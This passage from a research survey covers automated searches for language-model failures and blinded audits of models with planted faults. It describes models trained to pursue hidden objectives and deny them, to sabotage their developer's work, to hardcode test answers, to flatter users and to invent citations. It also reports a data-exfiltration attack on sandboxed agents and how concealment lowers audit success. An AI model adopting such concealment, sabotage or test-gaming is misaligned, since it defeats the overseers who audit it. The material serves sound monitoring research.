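Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a bare "I don't think so" makes it abandon 30% of its right answers and correct 60% of its wrong ones. If a monitor challenges every answer, the model loses 24 right answers and gains 12. Real users may be more selective. If they object to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones, the model corrects 9 errors and introduces two or three. Behavior that looks like sycophancy in the test would then help these users on balance. The balance changes again when the user supplies a document, which may be genuine or forged,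 so a monitor needs to test both kinds of document with both right and wrong initial answers.

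## Automated searches for unknown failure patterns

The experiments on overconfidence, false premises and pressure from users all tested for failures that researchers already had in mind. A monitor can run such tests on every new model as a fixed list of probes, but the list will find only the errors its author thought of. A thousand questions about invented people don't show how a model counts days. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, mention a model from a prominent AI laboratory that agreed with users too readily. Extensive offline tests missed the fault, which surfaced only after release.

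In an automated search, a program, usually another language model, writes new queries based on the target's earlier replies and asks more queries in areas where errors turn up. It still needs a starting point and a way to recognise errors, and both affect what it finds.

### How ProbeLLM chooses its questions

ProbeLLM, a program by Huang and colleagues, starts from benchmark questions that the target model has already answered wrongly. Suppose one of these questions is "How many days after 27 February 2023 is 2 March 2023?" and the target answered 4 instead of 3.

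The program can continue from this failure in two ways. A local search stays on the topic and changes the details, for instance to 30 April and 3 May. A broad search looks for topics the program hasn't covered. It groups the questions asked so far by subject, takes a typical question from each group, and has a language model write a new question unlike any of these, perhaps about chemistry. Using both helps because local search alone might produce hundreds of errors about dates, while broad search alone would produce scattered single errors without showing whether any of them recurs.

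Each new question branches off the question it was built on, so the search grows like a tree. To decide where to add the next question, ProbeLLM gives every candidate branch the score

score = *e*/*n* + β √(ln *N*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions already tried from that branch, *e* is the number the target got wrong, and *N* is the number of trials across all the branches being compared. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is a bonus for branches with few trials, and β sets its size.

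In an example with β = 1 and 13 trials, 10 trials were about dates and 3 were about chemistry. The target failed 6 of the date questions and 1 of the chemistry questions.

- Dates: 0.60 + √(2.565/10) ≈ 1.11
- Chemistry: 0.33 + √(2.565/3) ≈ 1.26

The next question will be about chemistry, even though dates have the higher observed failure rate, because chemistry's one failure in three trials is compatible with a true rate of 10% or of 70%. If the target answers correctly, the score for chemistry drops to 1.06 and the search returns to dates; otherwise, the score rises to 1.31 and the search stays with chemistry. At the start of each round, a score of the same kind determines whether the search is broad or local.

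A program that generates questions also needs correct answers to compare replies against. ProbeLLM generates only questions with checkable answers, and the model that writes them can run Python code or search the web. A few lines of code are enough to answer the date questions. An LLM judge then compares the target's reply with the reference answer. Human reviewers found the reference answer correct for 93.6% of the questions they checked and agreed with all of the judge's verdicts in their sample.

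The other 6% could do disproportionate damage. A wrong reference answer makes a good reply look like a failure, and the selection rule chooses more questions from areas where failures appear. A topic on which the question writer is often mistaken can therefore look like a weakness of the target.

### From wrong answers to described patterns

When the search has used up its budget, an embedding model converts each failed question, together with GPT-5.2's description of the error, into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Embeddings of the questions alone would tend to group all the date questions together. Adding the description "counts both the first day and the last" could place the February question near one about nights in a hotel, and away from a date question on which the target didn't account for a leap year.

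A clustering program then finds regions where many of these cases lie close together, and sets isolated cases aside. A language model describes each cluster from a few failures at its centre and a few at its edge. Each failure from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the target got right. In the example, the target might fail on 30 April to 3 May but succeed on 10 May to 13 May. The language model can then write that the error occurs when the interval crosses the end of a month. Without the nearby success, it might have written "cannot count days", which would predict many failures that don't happen.

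A boundary drawn this way is a hypothesis based on a few examples and needs testing on new questions. The clusters are also less stable than Huang and colleagues suggest. They repeated the clustering with 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination did so under 55% to 82% of them on average, depending on the target. For the five targets with published figures, 32% to 50% of the cases belonged to no cluster. Some of these may be isolated errors, and others may be the only visible examples of a rare pattern.

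Huang and colleagues also give a proof that local search will confirm a pattern, but its standard for confirmation is weak. The proof assumes that failures cluster and counts a pattern as confirmed once local search finds one more failure nearby. Even without a pattern, a target that fails on 20% of questions, whatever their subject, will fail at least one of ten questions 89% of the time.

### Twelve models and five benchmarks

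Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 search steps for each of five starting benchmarks. These covered exam questions, language understanding, short Python problems, everyday common sense and popular misconceptions. Models answered between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrongly, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. GPT-oss-20b had the lowest error rate, starting from the language benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, starting from the Python problems. For four of the models, they also clustered the failures on the original benchmarks.

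| Target model | Wrong answers, average of five searches | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Clusters from the original benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 19 | 4 |
| Ministral-14B | 65.0% | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8% | 10 | 4 |

When they mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained both kinds. This is the best evidence that the search found errors the benchmarks had missed. The search cost less than ten cents per question.

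Models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang and colleagues take the number of clusters as a sign of how varied a model's failures are. But part of the correlation is expected because every search had the same number of steps, so a model that failed more often produced more failures to cluster.

Of the twelve models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and phi-4 date from 2024, and even the newest are about a year old. In a separate comparison across generations, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. Few people writing a general benchmark would have thought to test for hyperfine splitting, a detail of the spectra that chemists use to study unpaired electrons, but one of GPT-5.2's remaining clusters concerned it.

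### Other ways to search

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, looked only for gaps in factual knowledge, using English Wikipedia as the source of facts. Their method, SEA, begins with 40 paragraphs from across the encyclopedia. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions on each, including rephrasings. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, SEA retrieves similar paragraphs and draws the next 40 from them. It stops using a paragraph to find others if the target does well on the ones already found that way. After 20 rounds, the target has answered 20,000 questions on paragraphs chosen from a collection of 28.8 million.

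On the same budget, SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, an earlier method in which a model invents test tasks from its own knowledge, and its cost per error was 599 times lower. This comparison somewhat overstates SEA's advantage, because the researchers counted failed tasks for the older method and failed paragraphs for SEA. The comparison with AutoBencher, which also retrieves pages from a knowledge base, is more even. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% for SEA and 30% for AutoBencher, and SEA's cost per error was a ninth as high. Writing the questions cost about $30 per target. Getting the answers cost from 35 cents for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length even over multiple-choice questions.

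Both ProbeLLM and SEA need reference answers. To test forecasts, whose answers nobody knows yet, Brown and colleagues instead searched for sets of probabilities that contradict each other. If a model gives event A a 20% chance, and event B a 50% chance if A happens, it must give a 10% chance to both happening. If it gives 30% instead, it has made an error regardless of what happens. Using this method, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated the connection between progress in quantum computing and the arrival of human-level AI. In another search, which used reference answers, they found that o3-mini tended to accept falsehoods when the prompt repeated them.

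An investigator agent starts with a given behaviour and searches for prompts that produce it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in three stages. They first trained a model to guess ordinary prompts from the target model's replies. Next they rewarded it for prompts that made the desired reply more probable. Finally they repeated this training with a penalty for prompts similar to those it had already found, because it otherwise tended to use one trick repeatedly, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence.

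In one experiment, the agent looked for prompts that led Llama-3.1-8B to support the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. With 25 prompts per misconception, it succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions. Some of these successes may not count as hallucinations. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the agent wrote a first-person horror story as the prompt, and the target continued it. The judge, also Llama-3.1-8B, was asked only whether the reply supported the claim.

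*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) also starts from a named behaviour. It extends BLOOM, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios from a short description of a behaviour, plays the user and scores the resulting conversations. The extended version uses earlier scores to revise its approach in later conversations. It also steers the target model's choice of words towards the behaviour, while excluding words that the target would hardly ever use at that point. It produced more of the behaviour than plain BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. One of the eight was harmless, a quirk that ChatGPT really had of bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations.

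| Method | What the monitor supplies | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | Starting questions | Text replies |
| SEA | A body of reference text | Text replies |
| Trained investigator agents | A reply or claim to look for | Token probabilities |
| BLOOM-WILT | A short description of a behaviour | Next-token probabilities |

A monitor that sees only text can't use the two methods that need probabilities. Those methods also find unknown conditions for a known behaviour, whereas ProbeLLM and SEA can find errors that nobody has named. All four still have some of the weakness of a fixed list. ProbeLLM needs questions with checkable answers, and SEA can't find an error about anything Wikipedia leaves out. Skapars and Manino concede that their auditor can't test a scenario it can't come up with. None of these searches can measure what share of a model's faults it has found, because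 that would require a model whose faults are already known.

### Why search results overstate failure rates

A search can find apparent patterns that are due to chance. Suppose a model fails on exactly 20% of questions in each of 100 topics, and a monitor asks ten questions per topic. The model will fail five or more questions in about three topics. If the monitor reports these topics as weaknesses with failure rates of 50% or more, it will be wrong about all of them. Asking 50 new questions on each would produce about ten failures per topic.

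An adaptive search makes the problem worse because it writes variants of the questions that exposed errors. When Song and colleagues ran the full SEA method, the overall error rate climbed from round to round. It barely rose when they drew paragraphs at random instead, so the higher rate came from how SEA chooses them. Brown and colleagues keep only the questions that the target answers wrongly, so the target's error rate on the final set is 100% by construction.

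The measured error rate also depends on which model writes the questions. Under ProbeLLM, GPT-5.2's error rate was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama-3.3-70B did. Oddly, the weaker writer seemed to expose more errors, possibly because Llama made more mistakes in its reference answers, each of which could count against GPT-5.2.

Giving investigator agents many attempts inflates their success rate. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 7% would produce an 85% success rate within 25 prompts. Under the same assumption, the rate would be 99.7% within 75 prompts, but Li, Chowdhury and colleagues reached 93%. So the target model seems to have supported some misconceptions readily and others hardly ever, and a single percentage doesn't show that difference.

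To compare finding a behaviour through steering with meeting it in ordinary use, Skapars and Manino counted how many unsteered replies it took before the best of them scored as high as one steered reply. The count ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour. Scores from unsteered replies didn't predict it well. For political bias, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B had nearly the same average score without steering, but one needed 63 replies and the other 491.

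To estimate a failure rate, the monitor needs a new sample. It should first fix the description of the pattern, including its boundary, then collect new questions that fit the description from a source without access to the target's replies. It should count every answer, including the correct ones. In the date example, the monitor might ask 100 new questions about intervals that cross the end of a month and find 31 failures, a rate of 31% (95% interval about 23% to 41%). Another 100 questions about intervals within a month would test the boundary. If the target fails on 4 of those, the boundary is well supported, but if it fails on 28, crossing the end of a month has little to do with the error. The monitor should exclude the original 6 failures in 10 from both calculations, because they are the reason it investigated this pattern.

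### When the judge is wrong

A fresh sample doesn't help if the judge misreads the replies. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) analysed 630 runs in which three models worked as agents inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Each run contained an attack, which was an instruction late in the task to send data out. An LLM judge read the transcripts and decided whether the attack had succeeded, while the sandbox recorded which network commands ran.

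| Type of attack | Model | Success according to the judge | Network commands executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy mental workload | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 0% |
| Action split into steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 92% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 98% |
| Both combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 13% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 70% |
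| | GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 58% |

In the first group, the judge's figures were 73 to 100 percentage points too high. The agents had described the harmful script, or written it out as a rehearsal, without running it, and a judge that sees only text can easily mistake this for running it. The judge also missed actions that agents did take. When the attack was split into steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 21 of 30 runs and executed network commands in the other nine, but the judge reported none of those nine.

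The largest gaps come from one type of attack and can't be extrapolated to factual questions, where a judge with a reference answer has a much easier task. They still show why a monitor should check an external record, such as a sent message or a changed file, wherever the failure would leave one.

Many failures leave no such record. *PQR* (2026), a search for realistic customer questions that shopping assistants answer badly, used a panel of three models to decide whether an answer was unhelpful. Measured against three human experts' judgments, the panel was right 76.7% of the time. It caught 82.2% of the unhelpful answers, and 77.8% of the answers it flagged were unhelpful.

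These figures would be worse on ordinary traffic. Together, they imply that over half of the answers in the comparison were unhelpful and that the panel wrongly flagged about 31% of the acceptable ones. If only 10% of answers were unhelpful, the same panel would flag about 8 real failures and 27 false ones in every 100 answers, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A judge that performs tolerably during a search, where failures are common, can therefore be nearly useless on the fresh sample meant to correct the search, so the monitor also needs human labels from that sample.

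### Shared errors and individual signatures

A pattern found in one model may be common to most of them. Song and colleagues tested each model on the questions that SEA had collected for the others. The results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.917 on the questions collected for GPT-4o, but only 0.423 on those collected for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained the smaller model to imitate the larger. A simpler reading is that the smaller model usually fails where the larger one does, and also fails on other questions. The link was weaker between model families, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

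Song and colleagues also plotted the paragraphs on which each model failed. Those for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini overlapped heavily, mostly in culture and the arts, while those for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were in largely separate regions. This separation may reflect individual weaknesses, or it may result from the search itself. Early failures influence where each search looks next, so two searches could end up in different regions even if the models were equally weak in both. Running SEA several times on the same model would show how much of the separation comes from the search path.

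Saban tested the question more directly by grouping tasks according to which models failed on them. He left one model out, built the groups from the others, and predicted which groups the omitted model would mostly fail. Predicting the majority result among the other models gave an AUROC of 0.74, and copying the result of the most similar model raised it to 0.88. A model therefore seems to share many of its failures with other models in general, and some of the rest with similar models.

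However, faulty scoring may explain part of this agreement. The four leading models used to select hard tasks all failed on 836 of them, and 809 of those came from just two benchmarks, MMLU (the exam-style test) and MBPP (a set of mostly basic Python problems). At least one of the four models failed on 491 of the 500 MBPP problems, but on only 29 of 164 in another set of short programming tasks. A mistake in running or marking the answers would explain this better than a shared inability to write simple programs.

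A scoring fault can also look like a weakness in one model. In multi-turn conversations, Saban found a group of 21 tasks on which GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time and four other models never failed. He attributes this to the testing software because no other model failed. But a real weakness specific to GPT-5.4 would produce the same figures, so only the transcripts could show which explanation is correct. In another group, of just ten tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded where the GPT and Claude models nearly always failed, and Saban rightly treats this as a lead to investigate.

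Models may differ more in how they fail than in where they fail. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several copies of a model cooperate on a task, and found that three models typically failed in different ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tended to give incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, and GPT-4o-mini tended to state wrong facts with confidence.

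This is compatible with SEA's correlations. SEA asked multiple-choice questions and recorded only whether the answer was right, so it could not distinguish a model that leaves out a fact from one that invents it. Two models could fail on the same obscure paragraph about a composer, one by giving a false date and the other by leaving the date out. Their errors would be correlated, but a user would still have good reason to treat the two models differently.

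The evidence for these signatures is thin, though. All three models are old and small, and GPT-4o-mini classified their failures. When Ma and colleagues had other models classify them, the judges often agreed on whether an answer was wrong but not on the type of failure. For example, when one system replied that its tools could not determine which country a legislator came from, one judge labeled the reply an empty answer and another labeled it a wrong fact.

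A better test would send the same new questions to several models of similar overall accuracy, let them answer in their own words, and have people classify a sample of the failures without knowing which model produced them. If the target invents dates in 40% of its failures and the others do so in 35% to 45% of theirs, the pattern is common to the group. If the others do so in only 5%, the pattern the monitor found is characteristic of the target.

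## Blinded audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by planting a fault in a model, giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they did, and comparing the auditor's report with the actual fault.

An audit can go wrong by missing the planted fault or by reporting a fault the model doesn't have. Neither error rate means much alone, since an auditor could avoid misses by reporting every conceivable fault, or avoid false reports by reporting nothing. False reports are harder to count than misses, because a reported fault that nobody planted may be one the model already had. To count them, researchers have to check each reported fault against the model. They also need to include unaltered models, to see how much an auditor reports when there is no planted fault.

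Anthropic tried the design in 2025, when four teams of researchers investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Human auditors can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use language models as auditors.

### Planted flaws in clinical prediction models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured both kinds of mistake. They audited clinical prediction models, not language models. Each model used 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, to predict one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang used patient data from a large 1990s trial to train four models for each outcome: a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up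 a separate curve for each input. They kept these eight models clean and made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all.

The models gave their predictions as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted risk. Each flawed copy had one of three flaws.

- An under-predicted subgroup. The flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds of patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. A predicted risk of 21.5% became about 9%.
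- A reversed risk factor. If *f*(*x*) is the clean prediction and *f*(*x*₀) is the prediction for the same patient without the factor, the flawed model returned 2*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*). A factor that had raised the log-odds by 0.8 now lowered them by 0.8.
- An implausible step. The flaw added or subtracted 1 for everyone above a cut point, such as an age of 69.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could run code that sent made-up patients to a model and returned the predictions. Its task was to describe the model and list any problems in a form that a program could check. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times in separate sessions.

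Liu and Yang finalized the judging rules before the first run. They also found that when a call failed, the tool's error message exposed the layer that added the flaw. They repaired the tool, then checked all 1,219 calls from the black-box runs and found no attempts to look inside the model.

| Planted flaw | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which a purpose-written script found it |
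|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

All three misses came from the same model, and the three runs on each of the other flawed models also agreed. The result therefore rests on 24 models rather than 72 independent trials, and the 95% interval for the 96% success rate is 80% to 99%. The missed flaw was the smallest reversal, of an effect of 0.29, while the others reversed effects of 0.44 to 1.75. One miss isn't enough to establish how large a flaw must be for GPT-6 Astra to detect it, especially since all the other flaws were large.

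The script had an easier task than GPT-6 Astra because it was written to look for three known kinds of flaw and had a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. Its results still show that finding these flaws did not require a language model once their form was known. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their prompt gave GPT-6 Astra much of the same help, so the test doesn't show what it would find without being told the kinds of flaw.

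### Real, trivial and invented problems

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. A program could check 1,089 of its 1,132 reports, and 60% of those failed, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25, enough to move a 21.5% risk to 26%. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by whether the audited model did anything like what the report described.

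| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Present for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described real but trivial effects. Nearly all of these small effects were steps in the boosted trees and the boosting machines, which predict in steps by design. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a 21.5% risk to about 24%. A doctor probably wouldn't care about a difference that small, but GPT-6 Astra had described the model correctly.

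Reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were much less reliable than reports of steps. A program could check 113 of them, and 62 (55%) described something it could not find in the model, compared with 9% for steps. Only 22 passed, and at most one of these described anything other than a planted reversal, since GPT-6 Astra found a planted reversal in 21 runs. Combining both kinds of report into a single rate of false reports hides this difference, and a wrong direction is the more alarming fault to report in a clinical model.

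The order of problems in the reports helped with flawed models but not with clean ones. In 68 of the 69 runs that found the planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra listed it first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only 6 of those runs. If 20 of 100 models had a serious flaw, then at these rates the top item would be that flaw for about 19 of them, but 70 of the 80 clean models would also have a top item. Checking each top item by program would remove about 50 of the 70. The remaining 20 might deserve attention too, since "clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw.

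GPT-6 Astra also had to write a formula that reproduced each model's predictions. Liu and Yang scored these formulas by R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that a formula accounts for. GPT-6 Astra's formulas averaged 0.976, against 0.959 for simpler ones fitted by an analyst. The median number of terms was 128 for GPT-6 Astra's formulas and 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with the weights available. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This is consistent with the argument that queries are enough to describe what a model computes. It doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws, because no flawed model was audited with its weights available.

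A faithful description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two conditions being worse together than separately. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. GPT-6 Astra also gave a probability that each relationship would hold. These probabilities had a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time. An auditor can also be overconfident, so a monitor shouldn't use the auditor's stated confidence to decide which reports to check.

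### AuditBench and its fourteen behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, ranging from flattering the user to inserting hidden messages into training data, in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour into four versions of the model, which made 56 models.

The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of hiding it. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way, and were then told in the system prompt that they were PRISM-4. Because the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them to deny it. The milder form of this training used examples of good denials, and the stronger form also penalised confessions.

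The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model working as an agent. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it had one more tool. It audited each target 16 times per configuration, so the overall success rate for each configuration comes from 896 runs.

| Tool added to plain chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
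| None | No | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the target | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 different inputs at a time. When the agent had to use the same three techniques without the helper, it scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with plain chat. The agent never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The gain thus came largely from sending many varied queries. These tools also need more access than an ordinary chat window provides, because the monitor has to write part of the model's reply or bypass the chat format.

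The scoring was lenient. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of them matched the planted behaviour. If the agent had known the 14 behaviours and named ten at random, it would have succeeded 71% of the time. It didn't know them, so the 58.0% success rate does reflect evidence from the target. But a successful report may contain nine wrong guesses, and the benchmark included no unaltered models, so unlike Liu and Yang's audit, it measures misses but not false alarms. Running the same agent on the original Llama and scoring its guesses against all 14 behaviours would show how many matches come from guessing alone.

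The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with milder concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. The best tool, raw text completion, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

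The likely reason is that a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will write more of them when given raw text to continue. The tool then recovers traces of the training data, which an ordinary model with the same fault wouldn't have. The 31% figure is probably more relevant for monitoring ordinary errors.

### Why reading the internals helped so little

Several of the tools in AuditBench read or changed the target's activations. On models trained on documents and given milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The white-box tools never matched the best black-box tools.

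Some of the tools produced misleading evidence. When the researchers pushed a target's activations towards honesty, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Other tools produced useful evidence that the agent couldn't interpret. One planted behaviour was hardcoding the expected answers to impossible programming tasks. A tool that translates activations into labelled features returned labels about the inputs and outputs of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Testing whether a model hardcodes answers is easy, but the agent didn't think to do it from the labels alone.

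White-box tools could help when a feature's label was directly about the subject. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the labelled features, and 14 with another white-box tool, which describes activations in ordinary language. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with batches of raw text, without using the model's internals.

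The ranking can change as tools improve. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small set of added weights that made these models describe their own behaviour. The agent succeeded 59% of the time when the same weights were added to the AuditBench models, against 53% with the next best method and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The scores of the older tools differ between the two papers, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% above. Shenoy and colleagues also report a high rate of false positives. With the weights added, models tended to describe behaviours used in training even when they didn't have them. AuditBench doesn't penalise this, since a wrong description uses up only one of the agent's ten guesses.

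The comparison therefore shows how well one small agent used particular tools, but it doesn't establish how much information the activations contain. It is still evidence against assuming that more access always improves an audit.

### Deference, flattery and invented citations

Three of the 14 behaviours are close to the errors that a behavioural map of an ordinary model would record.

A model with the deference behaviour agreed with users even when they were badly wrong. The agent identified this in 17 of 64 runs with plain chat and in 41 of 64 with summaries of Petri's conversations. An auditor can see deference only if it says something false and checks how the model responds, perhaps more than once, and Petri talks to the target for up to 15 turns. But the summaries made the agent worse at finding other behaviours. It identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs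 with plain chat and in only 37 with the summaries, partly because it followed up Petri's leads instead of exploring by itself.

Flattery was easy to find with plain chat because, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain, it appears in nearly every reply. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) measured how often some of the AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour in replies to ordinary requests. The share was over 80% for flattery and about 0.01% for a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. At those rates, an auditor needs two replies for a 95% chance of seeing the flattery at least once, and about 30,000 for the favouritism. An auditor that claims to work at Anthropic needs far fewer replies to see the favouritism.

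The agent also confused similar behaviours. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

The invented citations were confined to AI safety topics and appeared when the user asked for sources. Sheshadri and colleagues do not give a success rate for this behaviour in their text. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, actually showed their planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. The model with invented citations passed, but those with deference and flattery did not.

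A model could fail this check because the training hadn't worked, or because the original Qwen flattered and deferred to users nearly as much. In either case, an auditor that reported nothing unusual would have been partly right, but a benchmark would have scored its answer as a miss. These results concern the Qwen versions, so they don't undermine the 17 and 41 runs on Llama. But they show that researchers need to measure how much a planted fault changes a model's behavior before using that model to test an auditor.

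### False alarms about language models

A few studies have given auditors both altered and unaltered language models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. Random guessing would achieve this once in 32 tries, so the result is decent evidence of skill, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate well.

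On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations but left it out of its overall report, and their average scores looked like those of the benign models. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, which obscured a few serious cases. The human auditor found those cases by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A behavioural map that keeps only averages could also miss a rare, serious failure.

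False alarms can be common when the auditor works alone. *RSI Control* (2026) reports that a language model auditor with query access wrongly flagged 36% of benign models, mostly because it mistook the effects of ordinary narrow training for a planted habit.

Asking the model about itself can also produce false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, although nobody had trained it to invent them. Two Qwen models made the same admission on 1 of 40. The paper counts these as false confessions, but some may have been accurate, since Naser's audit of ten ordinary models showed that such models do invent citations. Prasanna and colleagues found clearer false alarms when they pressed an unaltered Llama to name its goal. It sometimes made one up, and 9% of its answers matched the planted behaviour of seeking an emotional bond with users.

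### How closely planted faults resemble ordinary errors

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small part of the model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that developed gradually throughout training. But the researchers also trained the models to deny their planted faults, which makes the faults harder to find. A developer is unlikely to train a model to conceal an ordinary fault, such as overstating its certainty.

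Planting a fault can also cause faults that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in 20.3% of the AuditBench conversations they sampled, the target continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. They traced this to mistakes in the data used for the stronger concealment training, corrected the data and retrained the affected models. Some of the retrained models still made up facts they couldn't know, such as the number of parameters in the fictional PRISM-4. An auditor that reported this real fabrication would have received no credit for it.

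Kane and colleagues provide some evidence that planted and ordinary faults have something in common. They trained models on examples of an unwanted behaviour while updating only a small fraction of the trainable weights, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it faster. This method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check from the original Qwen3-14B.

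Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which in rare circumstances claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Nobody planted this habit, and earlier researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. Kane and colleagues' test prompts didn't reveal it. When they updated 5% of the trainable weights, the model reached 64% of its score from updating all of them. For two behaviours that the earlier search hadn't found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%. An unplanted fabrication can therefore be as hard to trigger as a planted fault and leave a similar trace in how the model learns. The method requires fine-tuning access and examples of the suspected behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it gives a wrong result.

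### Why tables are easier to audit than text

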